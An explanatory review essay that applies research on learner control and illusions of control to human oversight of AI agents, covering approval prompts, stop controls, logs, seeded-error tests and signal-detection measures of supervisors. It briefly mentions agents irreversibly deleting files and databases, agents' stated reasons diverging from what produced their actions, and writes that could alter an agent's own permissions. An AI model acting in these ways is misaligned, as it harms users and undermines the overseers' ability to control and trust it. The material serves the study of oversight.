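# Perceived and effective control over AI agents: what research on learner control implies for human oversight

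## Kinds of control given to learners and to supervisors of AI agents

Learner control means that the learner, rather than a teacher or a program, decides some feature of instruction, such as the pace of a lesson or the next topic. Educational researchers have studied it since computers first entered classrooms. A related problem now arises when people hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions with tools, such as editing files or using websites. The person who hands over the task becomes a supervisor, who can pause the agent, answer its requests for permission and set how far it may run alone. This work, usually called oversight, is meant to catch and correct the agent's failures. The controls can make supervisors feel in charge whether or not they change what the agent does. Research on learners is relevant because students, too, have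 often liked the controls they were given, ignored them or used them badly.

### Learner control and program control

Under program control, the teacher or the software makes the decisions. *Learner Control Versus Program Control*, a section of a textbook on e-learning, uses two kinds of online course to show how this differs from learner control. A course that people take alone, in their own time, can let them choose topics, set the pace and skip examples or exercises. In a live virtual classroom, everyone usually follows the same sequence at the same pace.

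Pace is the most familiar dimension of control. A student can pause a recorded lecture to finish a note, but in a lecture hall the lecturer sets the pace. Learners control the sequence when they can choose the order of topics, for example by starting a driving-theory course with road signs and leaving motorway rules for later. Another course might unlock its chapters one by one. Control over content includes skipping material the course shows by default, such as a unit on fractions the learner already knows, and adding optional material. Control over help concerns hints, feedback and advice. One algebra program gives a hint when the student clicks for it, while another gives one automatically after two wrong answers.

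A course can give learners any of these kinds of control without the others. For example, it can require everyone to see every page but let them choose the order. A claim that "learner control" helps or harms therefore means little unless we know what the learners controlled.

In 1971 the US National Science Foundation hired the MITRE Corporation to build TICCIT, which delivered instruction through minicomputers and colour television sets. The agreement required the instruction to be learner-controlled. *TICCIT*, a design history by Gibbons and O'Neal, who worked on the project as graduate students, describes the system's special keypad. The RULE, EXAMPLE and PRACTICE keys called up a definition, a worked case or a problem. EASY and HARD changed the level, HELP gave a fuller explanation, and ADVICE offered suggestions on strategy. The lesson did not advance until the student pressed a key.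 The designers also argued at length over a WHY? key, but dropped it late in the project because the system held only stored displays and could not answer the question.

More than 5,000 students at two junior colleges used TICCIT. In mathematics, 16 percent completed the course, compared with 50 percent in ordinary classes. In English, 55 percent did, compared with 66 percent. Those who finished tended to score higher on later tests, but they were a self-selected group, so their scores are weak evidence that the controls taught them more. Some mathematics instructors also had classes three times the usual size. Gibbons and O'Neal report that Brigham Young University first let its own TICCIT students finish whenever they liked and saw the same low completion. When it made them follow a schedule within the semester but let them keep the keypad controls, completion rose above that of its standard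 courses.

An early controlled study from Stanford, *Comparison of Student Performance and Attitude Under Three Lesson-Selection Strategies* (Beard, Lorton and colleagues, 1973), randomly assigned 60 students of computer programming to three equal groups. One group could jump to any lesson at any time, another followed a fixed path, and in the third the program assigned longer lessons or extra problems according to students' scores. The researchers found no significant differences in performance or attitude. The students with free choice barely used it, perhaps because each lesson built on the one before, which gave them little reason to skip around. With 20 students per group, the study was likely to detect only a large difference.

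How large a difference is can be put on a common scale, the effect size, which recurs throughout this literature. It is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose students who choose their own exercises average 70 on a test, students without the choice average 66, and the standard deviation is 10. Then d is 0.4, and if scores follow a bell curve, the average chooser outscores about 66 percent of the other group. A negative d would mean the choosers did worse. The variant g adds a small correction for small samples. Each effect size describes a single outcome, so the same experiment can produce a sizable d for enjoyment and a d near zero for knowledge.

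Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. Choosing adds to that load. A beginner in statistics who must pick the next exercise has to compare options described in terms the course has only just introduced, while still absorbing the last lesson. Someone who knows the subject sees the same options as a few familiar things. Prior knowledge also affects whether guidance helps. In the expertise reversal effect, guidance that helps people with little prior knowledge stops helping, or harms, people with a lot of it.

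### AI agents and the controls their users get

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, define a software agent as a program that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal, using tools in an environment it can affect. This excludes software that only completes the line of code someone is typing. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, used more concrete criteria for the 30 products they catalogued. Among other things, each had to make at least three tool calls by itself, have write access to a computer and handle vague instructions. They also note that an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once somebody acts on it.

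Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that people oversee agents at four points: before the task, during planning, while the agent works and after it has finished. The available controls can be grouped in roughly the same way.

Before the task, the user sets how much the agent may do without approval. In the Manual mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode allows file edits in the working folder without asking. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user, and on current versions most interactive sessions start in this mode. A user who never changes the setting therefore supervises at a level the company chose. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that sets permissions by file location.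 At the default level, the agent edits freely inside the user's project folders but always needs approval to write elsewhere in the home directory, since such a write could alter the agent's own permissions.

The next kind of control is plan review, in which the agent reads, explores and proposes a plan, and the user accepts it, changes it or sends it back before the agent edits anything. One option Anthropic offers at this point accepts the plan and switches the session to auto mode with a single keystroke, so users who choose it also give up most later requests for approval.

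Those requests are approval prompts, which let the user allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. Products differ in how much control users have over these prompts. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares five commercial agents, the Claude chatbot lets people mark each permission "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode required explicit approval for every action under a permissions policy, and the researchers found no way to switch this off or approve actions in advance.

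While the agent works, the user may also be able to interrupt it or take over. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 22 systems, distinguishes between the two. An interruption pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user controls the task directly, for instance by typing into the browser the agent was using.

An agent can have more than one kind of stop control. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, in which software plans and runs experiments on automated instruments. Its Stop control cancels the agent's current turn. Its emergency stop also withdraws permission for autonomous work, refuses further submissions and keeps the experimental campaign from resuming until someone releases it. A separate switch for autonomous execution takes effect before the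 agent's next action that changes anything, and a person must approve each campaign once, including its budget. Someone who presses Stop expecting it to work like the emergency stop overestimates their control.

Logs show the agent's steps, live or afterwards, and sometimes its stated reasons. They let the user ask why the system did something, which TICCIT's students could not do. Feng and colleagues caution, however, that the stated reasons may not match the process that produced the action. They add that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the reader.

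The last kind of control is undo. *Plan Mode and Auto-Accept Mode*, a manual page for Command Code, another coding agent, describes checkpoints that the software saves before it modifies files, so that the user can rewind. Such checkpoints restore files but cannot reverse actions such as sending an email.

### Feeling in control, using the controls and changing the outcome

Suppose the treasurer of a British charity asks an agent to merge two lists of donations and send each donor a tax receipt. One list gives dates with the day first, but the agent reads the month first. It therefore records a gift made on 4 May, written 04/05, as made on 5 April, which is in the previous tax year. The treasurer pauses the agent six times to check the progress bar and the running total. The total is correct, so she resumes the agent each time, and the receipts go out with the wrong dates.

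The supervisor's perceived control, how far she feels able to direct what happens, is high because she could stop the agent whenever she liked, and did. Her exercised control is what she observably did with the controls. She paused the agent six times and resumed it six times, but rejected and tested nothing. Her effective control, how far her actions improved the outcome, is nil because the donors received exactly what they would have received if she had not intervened. A colleague who paused once, compared one record with the bank statement and corrected the date format would have exercised less control, measured in clicks, but had far more effect.

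Supervisors can also have more effective control than they perceive. A treasurer who long ago told the agent never to send mail without a second person's approval may feel like a bystander, yet that rule may be what stops the bad receipts. The definition of effective control includes the words "for the better" because intervening can make things worse, as when a supervisor changes a step that was right.

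Each sense of control needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers measure perceived control by asking people about it. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (Qin, Hao and colleagues, 2025) defines perceived learner control as students' perceived ability to regulate the pace, sequence and content of instruction, and measures it with four statements, including "I am able to control the way I learn". A record of clicks, pauses and tests is enough to measure exercised control. Effective control is harder to observe, because when an agent makes no mistakes, a careful supervisor and an absent one end up with the same result. Researchers therefore place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material to see who catches them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions for coding agents,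 between perceived, behavioral and effective oversight.

### Lessons and agents side by side

Many of the controls in the two settings have a rough counterpart.

| What the person decides | In a lesson | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Pausing a video | Pausing the agent |
| Order | Choosing which chapter comes first | Rearranging the steps of a plan |
| Content | Choosing which exercises to do | Choosing which files, records or log entries to inspect |
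| Help | Asking for a hint | Asking the agent to explain a step |
| Whether to go on | Pressing "next" | Answering an approval prompt |
| How much to delegate | Letting the program pick the next exercise | Letting the agent act without asking |

A supervisor's option to take over from an agent has no good match among learner controls, since a student who takes over from the teacher is no longer having a lesson. For the controls that do match, three differences limit how far results about learners apply to supervisors.

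Learners use control to understand material, whereas supervisors of AI agents use it to get a correct result. Pausing a video succeeds if the student understands more afterwards, even though it doesn't change the video. A supervisor can follow every step of an agent's work and still miss an error, or can ensure the result is right without understanding the work well, for example by checking a total against a bank statement. If pausing raises test scores in an experiment, we can reasonably expect it to help supervisors catch errors that require understanding the material. The experiment provides little evidence about whether pausing helps with other errors.

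Lesson material is also presumed correct. In the trial by Qin and colleagues, every group had the same slides and scripts, the course instructor wrote the test, and students were not asked to look for mistakes in the lecture. A student who is puzzled by something can sensibly assume at first that they have misunderstood it. A supervisor has to consider that the agent may be wrong, and the final output may not show whether it is. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that people must assess an agent's actions as well as its outputs, because an agent can reach a correct output for the wrong reasons.

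Finally, an agent's actions can be irreversible. A learner who skips a chapter can go back to it later and lose only some time. Dhanorkar and colleagues list agent errors that nobody could reverse, including deleted local files and databases that a coding agent from the company Replit erased. Timing therefore matters more to a supervisor than it usually does to a student. If the treasurer's seventh pause comes halfway through the mailing, some donors will already have the wrong receipt. Feng and colleagues observe that the value of an interruption depends partly on what happens to actions already under way, which the system might abort immediately or continue until the end of the step.

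## How people come to feel in control, and how to test whether they are

Feeling in control and having influence usually go together, because most deliberate actions, such as turning on a tap, have the intended effect. But people can also feel in control when the result would have been the same without their action, as it was when the charity treasurer paused her agent six times. Psychologists call this an illusion of control. Langer (1975) defined it in *The Illusion of Control* as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant".

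### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer suspected that people carry habits from games of skill into games of chance. Choosing well, practising and facing a weak opponent all help in a game of skill, so adding choice, practice or a weak opponent to a game of chance might make people overconfident. In the first study, people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous competitor, whose manner could not affect the result. According to the glossary entry *Illusion of control*, people bet almost 50 percent more against the nervous competitor.

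The best-known study used a lottery in which 53 office workers paid $1 each and the winner took the $53, so a ticket was worth $1 on average (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1996, *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*). *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the rest of the design. Each ticket was a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven workers chose their ticket, and the other 26 received one matched to a chooser's. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked each worker to name a price for selling the ticket back. Choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96.

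In another of the studies, nobody chose their ticket. Some people learned their ticket's three numbers over successive days, and others learned all three on the day they bought it. When the experimenter offered to swap the ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds, 64 percent of the first group kept the original, compared with 32 percent of the second.

People can ask a high price for a lottery ticket without thinking it is more likely to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave numbered tickets to 61 engineering students and offered an expensive truffle to anyone who would swap. Thirty-six refused, but only five of them thought their own ticket was more likely to win. When the researchers made the same kind of offer with pens, over 90 percent of students swapped. They argue that regret explains the difference, because a student who trades a lottery ticket and then loses may wish they had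 kept it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) add that active choices tend to make people expect more regret, and that some of the participants who chose their own card in Langer's study may just have liked the player on it.

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, registering their plans in advance. In the first, some people picked three numbers from one to six, while others received three at random. On a scale from 1 to 9, the choosers rated how likely they felt to win at 5.49 on average, and the others at 5.45. Letting people choose did not raise their bets in the later lotteries either. When the researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes, a minority of choosers rated their own box more likely to hold the prize. But ratings taken before the choice showed that these people had already favoured a box and then picked it. Monson, James and colleagues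 (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people and three boxes, and told everyone that the boxes had equal chances. Even so, 22.0 percent of choosers gave unequal odds, as did 22.2 percent of those who received a box at random and 20.7 percent of those who gave their odds beforehand.

Clark and Wohl reply that real lottery players choose birthdays because they already believe those numbers are special, and that choice is only one of several things that can contribute to such a belief. That is a fair defence of the wider idea, but choice by itself remains a weak cause of false confidence. A menu of settings may therefore do little by itself to make supervisors overrate an agent's chance of success. Unlike these lottery players, however, supervisors act and see results repeatedly.

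### Success that follows an action

In 1998 Thompson, Armstrong and Thomas proposed that people estimate their control with a rule of thumb, the control heuristic, based on whether they intended the outcome and whether they can see a connection between it and what they did. *Illusions of Control*, a 1999 review, adds that illusions of control are most likely when people are personally involved, know in advance which outcome they want and focus on success. The rule works well for light switches but fails when the outcome would have happened anyway, because it ignores what happens when the person does nothing.

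People are more likely to believe they have control when they have none if they succeed often. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* gives the example of people pressing one of two keys to make a happy face appear on a screen, when their choice of key has no effect. If the face appears 75 percent of the time, they report some control over it, but if it appears 25 percent of the time, they report little or none.

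Frequent action has a similar effect. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews two decades of the group's own experiments, many of which ask participants to play a doctor. Participants decide whether to give each patient a drug, and patients recover equally often with or without it. Those who frequently give the drug see many recoveries after treatment and few untreated patients, and they come to rate the drug as more effective than participants who give it less often do. In one version, half the participants played the doctor, and each of the others watched the exact sequence of treatments and outcomes from one of those doctors. Both groups overrated the drug to a similar degree, which suggests that what participants saw mattered more than whether they had acted themselves.

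A supervisor answering approval prompts is in much the same position. Suppose 95 of every 100 actions an agent proposes are sound, and she approves them all. She wants a good result, presses the button, and nearly always gets one. She never finds out what would have happened if the agent had acted without asking. None of these experiments involved AI agents, but if the findings carry over, a more reliable agent will make its supervisor feel more in control without giving her any more influence.

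### Controls that do little or nothing

Experimenters can also make people feel in control by giving them a control that has no effect. Clark and Wohl describe a study in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause anxiety. The researchers gave some patients a dial and told them it could lower the carbon dioxide. The dial did nothing, yet those patients had fewer symptoms and felt less anxious than the others. Some slot machines also have a button that stops the reels but doesn't affect the result, which the machine determines as soon as they start to spin.

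In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues used interviews and an online study to test dummy settings on social media feeds, where users can't easily tell whether a setting works. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was working at random. A supervisor who blamed themselves for the effects of a faulty permission setting would be slow to report it.

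A follow-up by some of the same researchers found a much smaller placebo effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed with no setting, a working "popularity" slider or a dummy slider that shuffled the posts. The dummy raised satisfaction only slightly, and a further test with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. Having a slider on the screen raised satisfaction only among people who used it. The follow-up used a random sample and tested rival explanations, such as people enjoying a shuffled feed for its own sake, so its lower estimate deserves more weight.

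A control can also be real but small. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) studied how people weigh control against benefits. In one of their three experiments, 211 people chose between an algorithm and a human expert to invest their money. Each option promised a return of either 3 or 21 percent, and either left the final decision to the participant or invested automatically. Across the three experiments, with 841 participants in total, both control and benefits influenced people's choices, and their relative weight differed between investing and dating.

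Human oversight can reassure people even when they have no control over an AI system themselves. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, finds strong evidence that people are more comfortable with an AI system, and more willing to see it adopted, when a human is involved. They may assume that the human can prevent mistakes, explain a decision or be persuaded to change it. The evidence that overseers reduce errors is much weaker, and some overseers introduce errors into correct output. In the review's hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same AI to plan treatment, but one applies the plans automatically and the other has doctors review them. Patients may trust the second hospital more even if its doctors approve every plan without reading it.

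### Influence as a difference in probabilities

Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, describe an indirect measure called intentional binding, which uses the fact that people perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. Like the ratings that Qin and colleagues collected, it captures only the experience of control. Measuring influence requires a comparison with what happens when the person does not act:

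influence = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Matute and colleagues illustrate this with a pill. If 80 of 100 patients who take it recover, and so do 80 of 100 who don't, its influence is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, however many recoveries the doctor has seen. If only 50 of the untreated patients recovered, the pill's influence would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A negative number would mean the pill hinders recovery.

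People's judgements of control partly follow this measure. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which pressing a button produced an outcome with probability 0.85. The researchers varied how often the outcome came without a press, and participants' ratings of control changed accordingly. Matute and colleagues report that people also judge accurately when experimenters tell them to test their influence by acting on only about half the occasions. This suggests that much of the illusion comes from acting at every opportunity.

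This calculation can mislead when applied to a supervisor, because people do not intervene at random. Suppose the treasurer pauses the agent mainly on messy jobs, and 70 percent of the jobs she pauses end correctly, compared with 90 percent of the rest. The difference is −0.2, but her pauses may still have prevented some failures. A fair test would randomly choose the jobs in which she may intervene, then compare their results with those of the other jobs.

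Approval prompts allow a more direct comparison, which asks whether her refusals depend on the quality of the action:

discrimination = P(reject given bad action) − P(reject given good action)

A supervisor who approves everything or rejects everything scores zero. A high score shows good judgement, but that judgement improves the outcome only if rejecting an action stops it and the agent then does something better.

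### Two supervisors who reject equally often

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general readiness to say no. In oversight, rejecting a bad action is a hit and rejecting a good one is a false alarm. Two numbers summarise a supervisor's record:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

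bias: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.2 becomes −0.84. A d′ of zero means the supervisor cannot tell good actions from bad. A positive c means the supervisor is reluctant to reject actions, and a negative c means the supervisor is eager to reject them.

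Imagine that two supervisors, Amira and Ben, each review the same 100 actions, of which 50 are bad. All the figures below are invented.

| Supervisor | Bad actions rejected | Good actions rejected | Difference in probabilities | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amira, a month later | 25 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.46 | 1.75 | 0.88 |

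Amira and Ben both reject 50 actions, so they look equally vigilant in a log that only counts refusals, but Ben does no better than chance at telling good actions from bad. A month later, Amira can still tell them apart about as well as before, but she has become reluctant to refuse and lets through 25 bad actions instead of 10. Ben needs more knowledge of the task or better information about each action, while Amira needs to refuse more readily, at least if a bad action does much more harm than a needless refusal.

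The same method works on people's judgements about their own control. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) had 48 adults make circular hand movements they could not see while watching a dot on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the others it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88 percent of the trials where they had it and on 36 percent of those where they didn't. False claims were more likely when the replayed movement resembled their own. A statistical model based on that resemblance alone explained 66.5 percent of the differences between people in their bias towards claiming control. Adding a general tendency to feel in control raised the figure only to 66.9 percent.

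People can have an illusion of control without being vain. If an agent revises its plan just after a supervisor comments on it, she can reasonably think she caused the change, even if the agent was about to make it anyway.

### Seeded errors, yoked designs and dummy controls

Seeded errors supply the bad actions for a table like the one above. The test must also include sound actions, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of errors. Seeding isolates supervisors' ability to detect errors, but the result may not carry over to ordinary work if planted errors are more frequent or more obvious than real ones, or if supervisors suspect a test.

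A yoked design isolates the effect of choosing. One person chooses, and a matched person receives the same sequence without choosing, as the observers in the drug experiment did. To apply this to oversight, researchers could let one supervisor pick 20 entries from an agent's log and show the same 20 to a partner. If the two find equally many errors, choosing the entries didn't help the first supervisor find errors in them. If the chooser finds more, choosing may have sharpened her attention, or she may have picked entries that answered questions only she had in mind.

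Researchers can use dummy controls to separate the effect of what a control does from the effect of believing in it. Hsu and colleagues compared groups with a working slider, a dummy slider and no slider. The difference between the dummy slider and no slider shows the effect of the belief, and the difference between the working slider and the dummy shows what the function adds. For an agent, the equivalent would be a pause button that changes the display while the agent keeps running, which researchers could test safely only in a simulation. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* notes that to show a feeling of control is false, the experimenter must know and be able to adjust the person's actual control, which is almost never possible outside a laboratory.

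### Whether the feeling is worth having anyway

Feeling in control may have value even when the feeling is false. In the experiments reported in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, people rated their control over a light bulb higher when it lit up more often, and those who felt more control kept trying longer as the rewards dwindled. Clark and Wohl cite research in which believing in control improved the well-being of people who had lost much of it through illness, grief or old age. A similar effect could matter in oversight, since a supervisor who thinks nothing she does makes a difference has little reason to keep reading the agent's log.

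People's willingness to use a system can also matter. If an algorithm forecasts better than its user, letting the user adjust its forecasts slightly can improve results even when each adjustment makes the forecast a little worse, because the user might otherwise ignore the algorithm.

Both arguments depend on the circumstances. Persistence helps in rehabilitation but ruins gamblers, and wider use of an AI system is a benefit only if the system is good enough. People can also feel in control because they have controls that work. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) replaced autoplay in a TikTok feed with videos that users had to start themselves, and users felt significantly more in control.

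Hsu and colleagues would accept dummy settings in rare cases, such as when a platform ignores a request for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder. Dummy controls on an agent are harder to justify, because a supervisor who wrongly believes that the pause button worked has no reason to cut off the agent's access to the files instead.

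## Control over the pace of a lesson

A pause button is the most obvious control that students and supervisors of AI agents have in common. Qin and colleagues studied the effects of being able to pause and ask questions in a randomized trial run from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Students took two modules of a general course on artificial intelligence in one of three ways. One group sat in a classroom with a human lecturer. Another watched recorded videos at their own speed and could open a separate chatbot for questions. The third had an AI lecturer that spoke in a synthetic copy of the human lecturer's voice, and they could pause it or interrupt it with a question. The researchers dropped 15 of the 140 students for giving nearly every statement in the questionnaire the same rating, which left 41 in the classroom group, 43 in the video group and 41 in the AI group.

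### Felt control and test scores in the Tsinghua trial

Students rated statements such as "I can autonomously decide the pace of my learning". Across the whole scale, felt control was 0.732 points higher in the AI group than in the classroom group, and 0.416 points higher than in the video group. Part of the gap with the classroom reflects the format. The gap with the video group is more interesting because those students could also pause.

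The test results are harder to interpret because the researchers' table and text differ. Scores are the proportion of 16 questions answered correctly, and both the table and the text put the AI group 0.128 ahead of the classroom group, or about two questions. In the table, 0.112 is the video group's lead over the classroom group, so the AI group is only 0.016 ahead of the video group, or about a quarter of a question. In the text, 0.112 is the AI group's lead over the video group, which would make the video and classroom groups about level.

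The table is more likely to be right. In their conclusion, the researchers mention an advantage over video only for felt control. They also report that students who spent less time on the lesson tended to score higher, which makes sense if the AI and video groups both outscored the classroom group, since both finished about half an hour sooner. On the table's figures, students with the AI lecturer felt more in control than those with the videos but learned about the same amount.

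Across all 125 students, the correlation between felt control and test score was 0.23, which means felt control accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in scores. Felt control was not significantly correlated with the number of questions a student asked, although asking questions was one of the main things students could do with the AI lecturer.

The researchers assigned students to lectures at random, so the results show that the AI lecture as a whole raised felt control, and that it raised scores compared with the classroom. But the researchers didn't randomize how much control students felt, so we can't tell whether that feeling raised scores. The AI group was higher on both measures, so pooling the three groups produces a correlation even if the feeling has no effect. As a rough estimate from the published statistics, the differences between groups would produce a correlation of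 about 0.12 by themselves. The remaining correlation, among students in the same group, is about 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this size.

The researchers also fitted a regression that adjusted for gender, age, study habits and earlier knowledge, and felt control still predicted scores. But they did not adjust for which lecture each student had received. Even within one group, a strong correlation could arise because students who follow a lecture easily come to feel in charge of it.

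### Why a pause can help

Speech and moving pictures soon give way to what comes next, while a reader can stay on a printed sentence until they understand it. Spanjers, van Gog and van Merriënboer (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of How Segmentation of Dynamic Visualizations Optimizes Students' Learning*, call information that disappears in this way transient. A viewer has to pick out the important parts, keep them in mind, and connect them with what comes next and with what they already know. The viewer can attend to only one of these tasks at a time, so they keep switching between refreshing their memory of the last point and working out the new one. If new material arrives too fast, they don't have enough time for both.

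A narrated animation might show a boat going uphill through a canal lock. The boat enters, the lower gates close behind it, water flows in from above, the boat rises and the upper gates open. A viewer who is still working out why the lower gates had to close may miss the water coming in, and then not know why the boat is rising. If the animation pauses after the gates close, the viewer can work that out before the water flows in.

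Pauses should matter most when a viewer has to hold several things in mind at once. Spanjers and colleagues compare an animation that names the parts of the eye, one after another, with an animation of how the eye keeps an approaching object in focus. People can learn the names one at a time, but to understand focusing they must see how several parts change together. Someone who already knows the subject has less to hold in mind.

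A stop between two steps may also help by showing where one ends and the next begins. Spanjers and colleagues give the example of a doctor putting a leg in plaster. While the doctor winds cotton around the leg, a viewer can predict that the winding will continue until the cotton covers the leg. Then the movement changes and a new step starts. People remember more about such boundaries than about what happens between them, but a beginner may not notice where they are.

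Both explanations may be true, but they differ on where the pauses should come. If the problem is that information disappears, almost any pause should help, even in the middle of a step. If learners need to see the structure, the pauses must come between steps, and someone who knows the procedure has to place them.

In *Reducing the transience effect of animations does not (always) lead to better performance*, Boucheix and Forestier taught 103 ten-year-olds to tie complex nautical knots from a video of hand movements or from still pictures. As the title indicates, slowing the loss of information did not reliably improve the children's performance.

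### Experiments with segments and pause buttons

In one of the best-known experiments on pacing, learners had only a little control. The lesson was a narrated animation of about two and a half minutes that explained lightning in sixteen steps. In the segmented version, as Mayer's *Segmenting Principle* describes it, the animation stopped after each step, every eight to ten seconds, until the learner clicked a button.

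In *When learning is just a click away*, Mayer and Chandler (2001) showed students the lightning lesson twice. In their first experiment, some students controlled the pace the first time and watched at normal speed the second time, while the others did the reverse. Those who controlled the pace first did better on a transfer test, which measures how well people apply what they have learned to new problems, but not on a retention test, which measures what they remember. Since everyone had the same two presentations, the advantage must have come from controlling the pace while the material was new. In a second experiment, students who controlled the pace both times did better than students who never controlled it, again on transfer but not on retention.

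Mayer puts the effect on transfer at d = 0.98 across three tests, which would mean that the average learner given a segmented lesson outscored about 84 percent of those given an unsegmented one. Mayer, Howarth and others later extended the idea to online slideshows. Qin and colleagues cite a 2019 slideshow study by Mayer's group as evidence that letting students work through manageable units at their own pace can improve comprehension.

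The benefit was more modest in a larger body of research, a 2019 meta-analysis by Rey and colleagues that combined 56 investigations with 7,713 participants and is reported in *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons*. Dividing lessons into segments improved transfer by d = 0.36, enough for the average learner to outscore about 64 percent of the comparison group, and retention by d = 0.32. (The retention figure is printed there as .032, but this must be a slip, since the range of uncertainty runs from 0.20 to 0.43.) Cognitive load fell slightly, and study time rose considerably. All these effects appeared even when the program, rather than the learner, decided when to continue.

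People may learn more from segments only because they spend longer on the lesson. Tabbers and de Koeijer (2010), in *Learner control in animated multimedia instructions*, found that learners who controlled the pace and order did better on transfer tests but took much longer. Whether such a gain is worth the extra time depends on what else the learner could have done with that time.

Hasler, Kersten and Sweller (2007), in *Learner control, cognitive load and instructional animation*, avoided this problem by having every child study for ten minutes, repeating the lesson if necessary. They taught primary school pupils why day and night occur, using four versions of the material. Two gave the children control, through an animation in segments or a continuous animation with stop and play buttons. The other two, a continuous animation and a soundtrack without pictures, gave them none. Children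 with the segments or the buttons scored higher than the rest and had a lower cognitive load, but only on the difficult questions, which required them to relate several facts. This is what we would expect if pauses help people hold several facts in mind at once.

Qin and colleagues misread Hasler's experiment when they cite it among studies that found little benefit, or even harm, from giving novices control without guidance. The children who could control the pace did better than those who could not.

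The result is odd because the children rarely used the stop and play buttons. Spanjers and colleagues note that most of those who could pause never did. Perhaps children who know they can stop an animation pay more attention to whether they are following it. If so, a control can be useful even when people hardly use it. Later experiments give this guess little support.

In *Effects of segmentation and pacing on procedural learning by video*, Biard, Cojean and Jamet (2018) taught a clinical skill to 68 occupational therapy students. Some watched a plain video, some had a pause button, and for others the video also stopped automatically at each step. Students learned the procedure best with the automatic stops, although the groups did not differ on a recall test. Those with a pause button hardly used it. In *Learning from interactive video*, Beege and Ploetzner (2025) controlled study time,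 as Hasler and colleagues had, in an experiment with 128 people and a video about clouds and lightning. Letting viewers navigate the video at their own pace had no effect on how much they learned or on their cognitive load. In *Learning with videos*, the education writer Stephen Downes quotes another study, in which a pause button helped older participants but not younger ones. He considers the study too small to generalize from.

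### Who uses the pause button

Outside the laboratory, people do pause videos, and they seem to have some sense of when pausing is useful. The German research institute IWM (2021) reported that users of online video platforms often pause at particularly complicated passages. *I determine my learning path, or not?* (Li, Wang and Wallace, 2022) describes an experiment in which people learned nautical knots from videos. Those who could pause, replay and change the speed did so often, especially for the difficult knots, and learned more effectively than those who had to watch straight through.

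This may be because a learner tying a knot can stop the video, try the next loop and see at once whether it has worked. Someone who has misunderstood how lightning forms gets no such sign, and may let the animation run because everything seems to make sense. Biard and colleagues suggest that novices don't understand a procedure well enough to know when to stop the video. Pausing at the right moment therefore depends partly on how well learners judge their own understanding.

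People may also fail to pause when they are struggling. According to a summary by the training company Intellum, researchers followed learners through a simulated medical emergency and measured their pupil size, an indicator of mental effort. About half of the learners never used the pause button, even when overloaded. Tabbers and de Koeijer found that people varied widely in how much they used the controls, and that these differences were mostly unrelated to prior knowledge, interest or involvement.

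### AI assistants that are slow by design

A designer can build a system that slows people down instead of relying on them to slow themselves. In *Pacing for Mastery*, Tran, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared fast, medium and slow AI assistants in introductory computer science courses at the University of California, Irvine. Students learned significantly more with the slow assistant, especially if they had less prior knowledge. More advanced students gained from the fast assistant at first, but then forgot enough to cancel the benefit. The medium assistant, which used the kind of instructions teachers typically write for these tools, brought no significant improvement.

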